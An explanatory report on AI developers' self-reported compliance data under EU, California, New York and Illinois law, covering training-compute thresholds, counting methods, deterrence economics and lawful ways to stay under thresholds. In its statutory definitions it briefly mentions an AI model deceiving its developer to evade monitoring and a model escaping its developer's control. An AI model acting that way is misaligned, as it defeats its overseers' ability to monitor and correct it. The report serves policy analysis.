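# The accuracy of AI developers' self-reported data and the avoidance of reporting thresholds

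## What AI developers must report and which thresholds trigger it

Companies that train large AI models know things about them that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how much computing the training took, which dangerous tasks the models managed in tests, and what has gone wrong since release. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require some of these companies to disclose some of this information. The developer compiles the information itself, and usually nobody else checks it before the developer submits it. These requirements apply only above set levels of computing or revenue, and the developer initially determines whether it has reached them.

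The public record can therefore go wrong if a company files a misleading report or stays below the reporting threshold.

### Counting training compute

All four laws use training compute as a trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The thresholds that matter most are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Regulators favor compute as a measure mainly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. In *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission argued that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, so one threshold can cover both. The Commission also conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

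One way to calculate the number starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, on which it trains. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how the parameter should change in response to the model's error takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count. A model with 250 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the European threshold of 10^25 and less than a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26.

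The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the same model trained on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 65 days (about 5.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The product of the number of chips, peak speed, time in seconds and utilisation is again about 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

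The result of the hardware method depends heavily on the utilisation figure, which outsiders rarely know. For example, 25,000 such chips running for 120 days would perform about 9.85 × 10^25 FLOP at 38% utilisation, just under the American threshold, and about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40%, just over it. The calculation also has to use the peak speed for the numerical precision of that particular run, because chips run faster at lower precision.

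The annex to the Commission's guidelines covers both approaches. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, also covers both and suggests comparing their results to verify a declared figure. It warns that the estimates are harder to make for models with complex architectures. Both approaches also require deciding which computing work to include in the total, which developers and regulators still dispute.

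### The four laws

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is older than the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more operations than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature settled on the same threshold, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

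California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. That replacement, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original provisions with new ones that closely follow California's, often word for word. Illinois came third, in July 2026, with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety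 Measures Act*.

The three state laws define two levels of developer. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a broadly capable model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the important reporting requirements apply to large frontier developers.

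The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and uses it to classify models. It divides general-purpose AI models into ordinary ones and those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left this presumption unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

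| Law | Who is covered | What developers publish | What they send to an agency | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 FLOP); more duties for large ones (also over $500 million revenue) | Transparency report for each new model. Large developers: frontier AI framework, summaries of risk assessments | Critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: summaries of risks from internal use, normally every 3 months | January 2026 |
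| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours. Large developers: internal-use summaries; ownership statement every 2 years | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours. Large developers: internal-use summaries; yearly ownership statement; redacted audit report | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
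| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties where there is systemic risk (presumed over 10^25 FLOP) | Summary of training content | Notice within 2 weeks of crossing the threshold; serious incidents; technical documentation on request | August 2025 |

A *frontier AI framework* is the document in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer is then legally bound to follow what it wrote. All three statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

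In its *transparency report*, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on a product page anyway. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

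The cases that count as *critical safety incidents* are also narrower than the phrase suggests. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or physically hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer's own employees judge whether it shows such an increase. The reporting period also depends on what the developer knows. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

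None of the three state laws includes the compute figure in its list of required contents. A company that is subject to SB 53 because it used more than 10^26 operations on a model can comply fully without telling anyone how many it used. The agencies in New York and Illinois prescribe the form for the ownership statement and could conceivably ask for the number there, but the statutes do not require them to.

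In the EU, *Annex XI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training, the training time, the number of parameters, and known or estimated energy use, among other things. This duty also covers models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The main exception is for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they carry systemic risk.

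*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, and to include the information that shows this. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also use other criteria to designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold. No state agency in the US has an equivalent power, so a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

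Under all four laws, the compute figure that decides coverage may also be a forecast. The EU duty can arise before training ends, and in California and New York the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started a run and intends to use enough compute. Erben and colleagues discuss a trigger when a developer commits resources to the main training run, and they note that the rules still need to specify how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

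### Who reads the reports and who has to check them

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. In the three states, they may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers send incident reports and the summaries about internal use to a state agency, and all three legislatures exempted these documents from public-records requests. The agency is the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. In Illinois, incident reports also go to the attorney general.

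Late amendments to California's bill removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and replaced them with confidential summaries for the state, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. As a result, outsiders can read about the risks of models that customers use, but the law does not entitle them to read about models that a company keeps for its own staff.

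Most European reports are not public. The summary of training content is public, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the notification goes to the Commission, and providers hand over the technical documentation, including the compute figure, only when the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) or a national authority requests it.

The law requires very few people to check what developers report. Officials in all three states must review incident reports, but the statutes do not define "review", and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect a developer's records for these reviews. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to verify what developers write in their frameworks and transparency reports. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required yearly outside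 audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them before passing the bill. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and those begin in 2028.

The European Commission must consider the arguments of a provider that contests its classification, and it can demand documents. Article 52 does not require it to recalculate a figure that the provider has declared.

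*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it. That is a fair account of what the law permits, but it somewhat overstates what the law guarantees, since the only check the statute makes compulsory is a review of incident reports that the public cannot see. The paper also says that the state will need to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

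The threshold is the weakest part of the reporting rules. A company that calculates its largest model's training compute as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, files nothing with any of the three states. It does not have to certify the figure or show the calculation, and no official has to ask. If the figure is wrong, whether by accident or on purpose, only the company has the records that would show the error.

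### Misreporting and threshold avoidance

"Inaccurate" covers several different faults in a report, and they call for different evidence. An imaginary developer, Norvale, can illustrate them.

A report is *false* if it contains an untrue statement. For example, Norvale's report is false if it says that outside evaluators tested whether its new model could help people develop biological weapons, when no outsider had access to the model.

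A report is *incomplete* if every sentence in it is true but it leaves out something it should include. For example, Norvale ran five risk assessments but summarises only four. It omits the fifth, which had the worst result, without noting a redaction.

*Inconsistent* reports contradict themselves or each other. For example, Norvale tells the AI Office that it used 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but tells its investors that the same model took 4 × 10^25. One number may be wrong, or both may be honest counts of different work, so an inconsistency is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that anybody lied.

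A *favourably framed* report is accurate and complete but gives the reader a better impression than the facts support. For example, Norvale announces that its new safeguards have halved the success rate of attempts to misuse the model. The rate did fall by half, from 80% to 40%, and both figures are in an appendix.

These faults differ in how easily an outsider could catch them. Anyone can find an inconsistency by comparing two documents, and a patient reader with some technical knowledge can spot framing. But usually only someone who was present or has access to the underlying records can detect a false statement or an omission. The law also treats these faults differently. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule much more clearly covers Norvale's phantom evaluators than its boast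 about halved misuse.

*Threshold avoidance* differs from inaccurate reporting because no report is due. Suppose that Norvale, which has never trained a frontier model, plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and, on its lawyers' advice, cuts the plan to 9.8 × 10^25 before training starts. It has not lied or broken SB 53, which never applied to it. If it had begun the larger run and stopped early, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day, because the definition counts the compute that a developer intends to use. A developer might also try to stay under a threshold by leaving some of the work out of the count or keeping revenue in a company that is not an affiliate, but not all such methods are lawful. If the true total is above the threshold, Norvale must report even if its own records show a lower figure, and failing to do so is a violation.

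Avoiding a reporting threshold does not always harm the public. The legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a developer that builds a smaller, weaker model to escape the reporting requirements is arguably one the law was meant to leave alone. Avoidance is a problem when a model just under the threshold is as capable as those just above it.

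An undercount is also more likely to leave a written record in the EU than in the US states. An EU provider that understates a model's training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP must normally still enter that figure in its technical documentation, so the avoidance relies on a false document. The AI Office can demand this documentation and compare the figure with the parameters, training time and energy use it also lists. In the US states, a developer can undercount without producing any document.

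New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, and the Commission must publish its list of models with systemic risk, so a competitor or journalist can at least notice if a developer or model is missing. California publishes no such list. However, by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

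## Economic theory of truthful self-reporting

A developer usually knows whether its report is accurate, but the regulator usually does not. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in crime, taxes, pollution and insurance. Their models show when a firm that cares only about money would report the truth.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying. A rule-breaker collects the gain either way and pays the penalty only if someone catches and convicts them. If a firm treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, it obeys the rule when

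probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose that Norvale, the imaginary developer, has $20 billion in annual revenue and can save $5 million on extra safeguards by leaving a bad test result out of a report. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so Norvale would still gain $4 million even if the state were certain to catch it. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which for Norvale is $600 million. With a fine that large, the omission loses money on average if the chance of detection is above about 0.8% ($5 million divided by $600 million).

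The California result assumes that Norvale keeps its saving even if it is caught. If it also had to pay for the safeguards when caught, the omission would become unprofitable once the probability of detection passed 83%, which is still higher than most regulators could expect to achieve.

Becker pointed out that catching people takes up the time of police and judges, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. This favors rare checks and heavy penalties. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when a penalty seems too harsh, and $600 million for one missing test result might well seem so. If Norvale expected to pay only a tenth of the maximum, the necessary probability would rise to about 8%.

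The maximum fine is public, but people can only guess the probability of detection. In California, detection depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### Further losses and larger gains

A company that gets caught may face several fines, lawsuits from customers or investors, and lost business, all of which count toward the penalty in the condition. The table shows how they change the result for Norvale's $5 million omission.

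| What Norvale loses if caught | Total loss | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| Eight $1 million fines, for repeating the omission in eight documents | $8 million | 62.5% |
| One $10 million fine | $10 million | 50% |
| One $1 million fine and $200 million in lawsuits and lost business | $201 million | 2.5% |
| One fine of 3% of revenue | $600 million | 0.8% |

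An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The original maximum would have made it possible, but still difficult, to deter this omission.

Extra violations strengthen deterrence only if the gain does not grow with them. If Norvale leaves out eight different results and saves $5 million on each, eight fines of $1 million do not deter it.

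The threat of losing business can deter false reports far more than a small fine, but only if customers would find out, and developers send some of their reports to state agencies in confidence. Concern for reputation can also make lying more attractive, because an honest report of a dangerous result may drive customers away or delay a release.

Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, suggests that the gain can be much larger than $5 million. Under earlier versions, a model that reached certain capability thresholds would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities,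 as quoted in Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If an omission saves a release worth $300 million, even a $600 million fine deters it only when the chance of detection is above 50%.

### Checking only some reports

Regulators do not have to check every report. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows how well its project did and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If each report is either certain to be audited or never audited, the best contract is a fixed payment, with an audit only when the firm says it did too badly to pay. The investor doesn't need to check the profits of a firm that pays, because it gains nothing by lying about them, while a firm that falsely says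 it cannot pay will be audited.

Townsend then showed that auditing claims of poverty at random can deter lying at a lower cost than auditing every claim, as long as the probability of an audit is high enough.

For AI reports, this suggests checking the statements that a dishonest developer would most like to make, such as a claim that tests found no serious risk. With a $600 million penalty, randomly checking 1 report in 100 would deter Norvale's omission if every check uncovered it. If checks uncovered only a tenth of such omissions, the regulator would have to check about 1 report in 12. This problem does not arise in Townsend's model, where audits always reveal the truth.

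The model also assumes that there is a claim to check, but a US developer that estimates its training compute at below 10^26 FLOP never files one. The regulator also has to keep checking even when it finds no misreporting. If the scheme works, there will be none to find, and a legislature may see that as a reason to cut the budget.

### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing. A firm that has broken a rule will report itself if

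reduced penalty ≤ probability of detection × full penalty

With a 2% chance of detection and a full penalty of $600 million, Norvale expects to lose $12 million by staying silent. It will therefore confess if the reduced penalty is $12 million or less. Setting the reduced penalty at $12 million leaves deterrence unchanged, because breaking the rule costs Norvale $12 million on average whether or not it confesses. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating firms that confess. If the reduced penalty were $3 million, Norvale could gain $5 million from its omission, confess, and keep $2 million.

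The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts in actual laws were often too small to persuade anyone. They noted that some firms underestimate the risk, some know detection is unlikely in their own case, and some do not realize they have broken a rule.

In their model's best scheme, the regulator is most likely to check firms that report no violation, because a firm that lies in this way can avoid the largest penalty. It never checks firms that admit the most serious violation. Suppose that the reduced penalty is $12 million for the most serious violation and $6 million for a lesser one, with the same $600 million maximum for lying. The regulator should then check 2% of reports of no violation, about 1% of reports that admit the lesser violation, and none that admit the most serious one.

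The three state laws do nearly the opposite. Officials must review incident reports, but no official has to check a developer that reports no incidents. Reviewing the reports is still useful because early warning can limit the harm. But it directs attention to companies that admitted a problem rather than to those that may be hiding one.

Several writers want similar leniency for AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near-misses.

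Protection from lawsuits may matter more than a discount on the fine. Suppose that exposing Norvale's omission would bring $50 million in private lawsuits, whoever revealed it. With a 2% chance of detection, silence costs an average of $13 million (2% of $650 million). A public confession costs $50 million in lawsuits even if the regulator waives the whole fine, so Norvale stays silent. Confidential reports avoid some of this cost but keep customers and researchers from learning what happened.

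### Honest mistakes and vague rules

So far, an investigator who looks at a report can tell whether it breaks the rules. Kaplow and Shavell also considered investigators who make mistakes. Some miss real violations, and others find violations where there are none. Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, because the guilty pay less often and the innocent pay too, which makes honesty less rewarding. The expected penalty that deters a firm becomes

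probability of a check × penalty × (1 − share of violations missed − share of honest reports wrongly penalized)

If investigators miss 30% of violations and wrongly penalize 10% of honest reports, only 60% of the deterrent effect remains. To deter Norvale's $5 million omission with a $600 million penalty, the regulator then has to check about 1.4% of reports instead of 0.8%.

Vague rules are likely to increase both the share of honest developers who are found liable and the share of dishonest developers who escape liability, because investigators may disagree about whether a summary of a test was misleading or which computing work counts toward a training total. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce the number of honest developers who are liable, but some dishonest ones will also be able to use it. Whether the exception strengthens or weakens deterrence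 depends on which effect is larger.

A penalty cannot make a firm report a fact it does not know, but it can give the firm a reason to keep better records if the law also punishes careless mistakes.

### Why thresholds reward staying just below them

In economics, a *notch* is a point where a small change in behavior causes a sudden jump in what someone owes. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, applied the term to many kinds of tax policies. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out the theory for Pakistan's income tax, in which crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income.

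For example, suppose the tax rate is 5% for people who earn up to 100,000 rupees and 10% for those who earn more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 90,900. A person has to earn about 105,600 to keep 95,000 again. Nobody who understands the system should want to earn an amount in between, since they could work less and keep more. Some people who would otherwise earn a little over 105,600 will also cut back, because the small extra income is not worth the effort.

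If the 10% rate applied only to income above 100,000, someone earning 101,000 would keep 95,900. Economists call this a *kink*. Earning more always leaves the person with more money, so they have much less reason to stop at 100,000.

A reporting threshold for AI imposes its full compliance costs as soon as a developer crosses it. For example, suppose these costs are $10 million at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and each additional 1% of compute adds $2 million in profit. A run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP would earn an extra $6 million but cost $10 million in compliance, so the developer would do better to stop just below the threshold. At 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, the extra profit would equal the compliance costs. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be $200 million, and the compliance costs would hardly matter. The theory therefore predicts that developers will avoid the threshold if they would otherwise end up slightly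 above it. The affected range widens if they can make up for lost compute in other ways, such as reusing existing models, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes.

Now suppose compliance costs rise by $0.5 million for each 1% above the threshold, up to the same $10 million. Every additional 1% of compute still leaves the developer $1.5 million better off, so it has no reason to shrink the run.

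Graduated duties also reduce the gain from underreporting. A developer that has used 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP but records 0.99 × 10^26 avoids $10 million in costs under the single threshold and $1.5 million under the graduated rule. With a $600 million penalty, the detection probability needed to deter this falls from about 1.7% to 0.25%. A $1 million penalty would not deter it under either rule, because even the smaller gain exceeds the penalty.

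Another argument for graduated duties, unrelated to avoidance, is that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are sharp cutoffs, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. But graduated rules are more complicated, and they may require reports from developers who would be exempt under a single high threshold.

Existing laws are already partly graduated, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows for California. A company below the revenue threshold takes on relatively few duties when it crosses 10^26 FLOP. A company above that threshold takes on nearly all of its duties with its first frontier model and far fewer with its second. In the EU, most providers must document their compute even below 10^25 FLOP, so crossing that line adds to duties they already have.

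### The argument that penalties discourage disclosure

Heavy penalties may also lead companies to investigate less, write less down and choose vaguer words. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns that companies may bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites signs of this in cyber insurance.

The deterrence condition supports this argument for information that a company is free to leave out. Suppose that publishing a detailed account of its weakest safeguard would earn Norvale goodwill worth $500,000, with a 0.2% chance that a regulator later judges the account misleading. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost of publishing is $2,000, and Norvale publishes. If the fine is $600 million, the expected cost is $1.2 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so Norvale leaves the account out.

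For information that the law specifically requires, the effect of a heavier fine depends on how the law treats omissions. If leaving out a test result carries the same penalty and the same chance of detection as misstating it, a developer can't protect itself by staying silent, and a heavier fine favors disclosure. Frontier AI frameworks pose a problem because they bind the developers that write them, so each additional promise is one more that a developer could break.

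Gallagher, who writes about work by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, sees this happening at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to reducing risks and grew largely out of practices it had followed for years. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company has also argued that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments.

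Even if Gallagher is right, the case is weak evidence against heavy fines, because the maximum fine was only $1 million. A company might write cautiously because any legal finding against it would be embarrassing, however small the fine. More specific rules about what a framework must contain would leave less room for vagueness.

The worry that developers will suppress investigations is harder to answer, because Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that firms know what they have done, and a developer can choose not to find out. California's reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report any. A heavier penalty for failing to report known incidents makes ignorance more attractive, unless the law also requires the company to look for them.

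Leniency could encourage companies to report the incidents they find. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites European aviation rules that make reporting compulsory but do not punish the people who report. Those rules mainly protect individual employees, such as a pilot who admits a mistake. An AI company could profit from the violation it reports, so giving it full immunity would be riskier.

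## Which computing work counts toward a training threshold

A developer whose model would fall slightly above a threshold can count less of the computing work instead of shrinking the training run. This is sometimes legal because the rules only partly specify which work belongs in the total.

Suppose Norvale builds a new model. It makes two attempts at *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and abandons both when they go wrong. It also trains a separate "teacher" model and uses it to write practice problems with worked answers, known as synthetic data. The third pretraining attempt succeeds. Norvale then applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

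| Work included in the count | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Running total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Teacher model and synthetic data | 3 | 12.5 |
| Discarded runs | 2 | 14.5 |

All four totals are for the same project. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 10 in these units, so Norvale is a frontier developer only by the last two totals. It can get from 14.5 to 9.5 without falsifying any number.

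### What the rules include

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires the computing total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. Counting all of this brings Norvale's total to 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

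SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs. The attorney general could reasonably argue that the word "include" means the law's list is not exhaustive, and that generating the training data was part of the computing Norvale used to train the model. Norvale could also reasonably reply that the legislature listed everything it wanted counted.

The European Commission's guidelines have a much more detailed annex. Its general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what does and doesn't count. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

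| Computing work | SB 53 | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Discarded runs and experiments | Not mentioned | Does not count if only people learned from them |
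| Training an older model that the developer builds on | Counts toward the model, less clearly toward the developer | Counts, but a company that modifies someone else's model may be exempt |
| Computation when customers use the model | Not mentioned | Does not count |

Several leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute treats compute as a useful stand-in until regulators can base thresholds more directly on what models can do. The Forum favors counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. It also leaves out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. The Commission agrees on leaving out recomputation.

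Under the Forum's approach, Norvale's discarded runs clearly do not count. Training a separate teacher and using it to generate data would not naturally be part of the new model's end-to-end training either. That leaves 9.5 × 10^25 if "end-to-end" extends through reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning

Even where a rule plainly includes reinforcement learning, a developer can miscount the computation. The usual formula, six operations per parameter for each training token, omits the computation used to generate the attempts the model learns from, which is about two operations per parameter for each token generated. If the model generates four attempts of equal length and trains only on the best, generation adds about 8 operations per parameter for every token it trains on, making the total about 14 instead of 6.

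SB 53 requires developers to include "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both writing attempts and updating the model's parameters. The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold should cover both too. But for models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including when it decides whether a model is general-purpose. A provider could argue that writing rejected attempts does not contribute directly.

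### Synthetic data and teacher models

If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose 2 of the 3 units in Norvale's teacher-and-data row went into training the teacher and 1 into generating the data. The Commission's method then gives (7 + 2.5 + 1) × 10^25 = 10.5 × 10^25. That total would put Norvale above the American threshold if California used the same method, but Norvale is below the threshold if SB 53 covers only the work it lists.

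If Norvale's project were one-tenth the size, its total would be 1.05 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. Norvale could then avoid having to notify the Commission by publishing its practice problems. The Commission exempts compute that went into publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material, so the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24. However, competitors could train on the published problems. Norvale could also lower its total by training the teacher for longer so that it rejects fewer samples, because generating rejected samples counts toward the total and training the teacher does not.

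The Commission also accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8.1 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.053 × 10^25, which is more than this smaller project's true total. The 30% allowance does not protect a provider that knows its estimate is too low, and the provider has to document its assumptions and uncertainties. But an official who finds that the true figure was over the threshold still has to show that the provider did not honestly believe the lower figure.

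Exempting a teacher model's compute matters most when the teacher is very large. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on a teacher's output, which passes on some of what the teacher learned and takes far less compute than training the teacher did. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, describes a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled model that falls below the threshold.

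SB 53, which California passed later, partly closes this gap. A company that trains the teacher model is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model, and a large frontier developer must send California summaries of any assessments of the risk from using the teacher internally. But the distilled model is not a frontier model, so the developer can release it without a transparency report.

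In the EU, the duties depend on whether a developer places a model on the market. The Commission says this can include using a model internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Using a model to teach a commercial one might qualify, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before releasing them.

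Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a regulator could either cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from other models, to 10^25 FLOP in the US and 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The first option suits cases where the teacher is hidden, though the regulator would have to find out about it.

The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. Some of it compares only model sizes. For example, TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it learned from, but this does not show how much compute TinyBERT would have needed to perform as well without learning from BERT. In the paper's direct comparison of language models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. That is a factor of 2.5, which would put the American threshold at 4 × 10^25 rather than 10^25. Savings of about ten times at equal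 performance come from reinforcement learning, where new agents learned from previously trained ones. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

### Discarded runs and the cost of DeepSeek-V3

The Commission doesn't count computing work that improved a model only through what people learned from the work, such as exploratory research. Norvale's two failed attempts at pretraining would usually be left out for this reason. But if the third attempt had started from a saved copy of the second, the work up to that copy would count because it shaped the final model. An official would therefore need the training logs to check whether work labeled "discarded" should count.

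The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. The report stated that these figures covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people nevertheless repeated "under $6 million" as the cost of creating the model.

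The report divides the hours into three parts: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the training after that. In the last stage, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from one of its R1 models into the new model, but the breakdown has no entry for training that R1 model.

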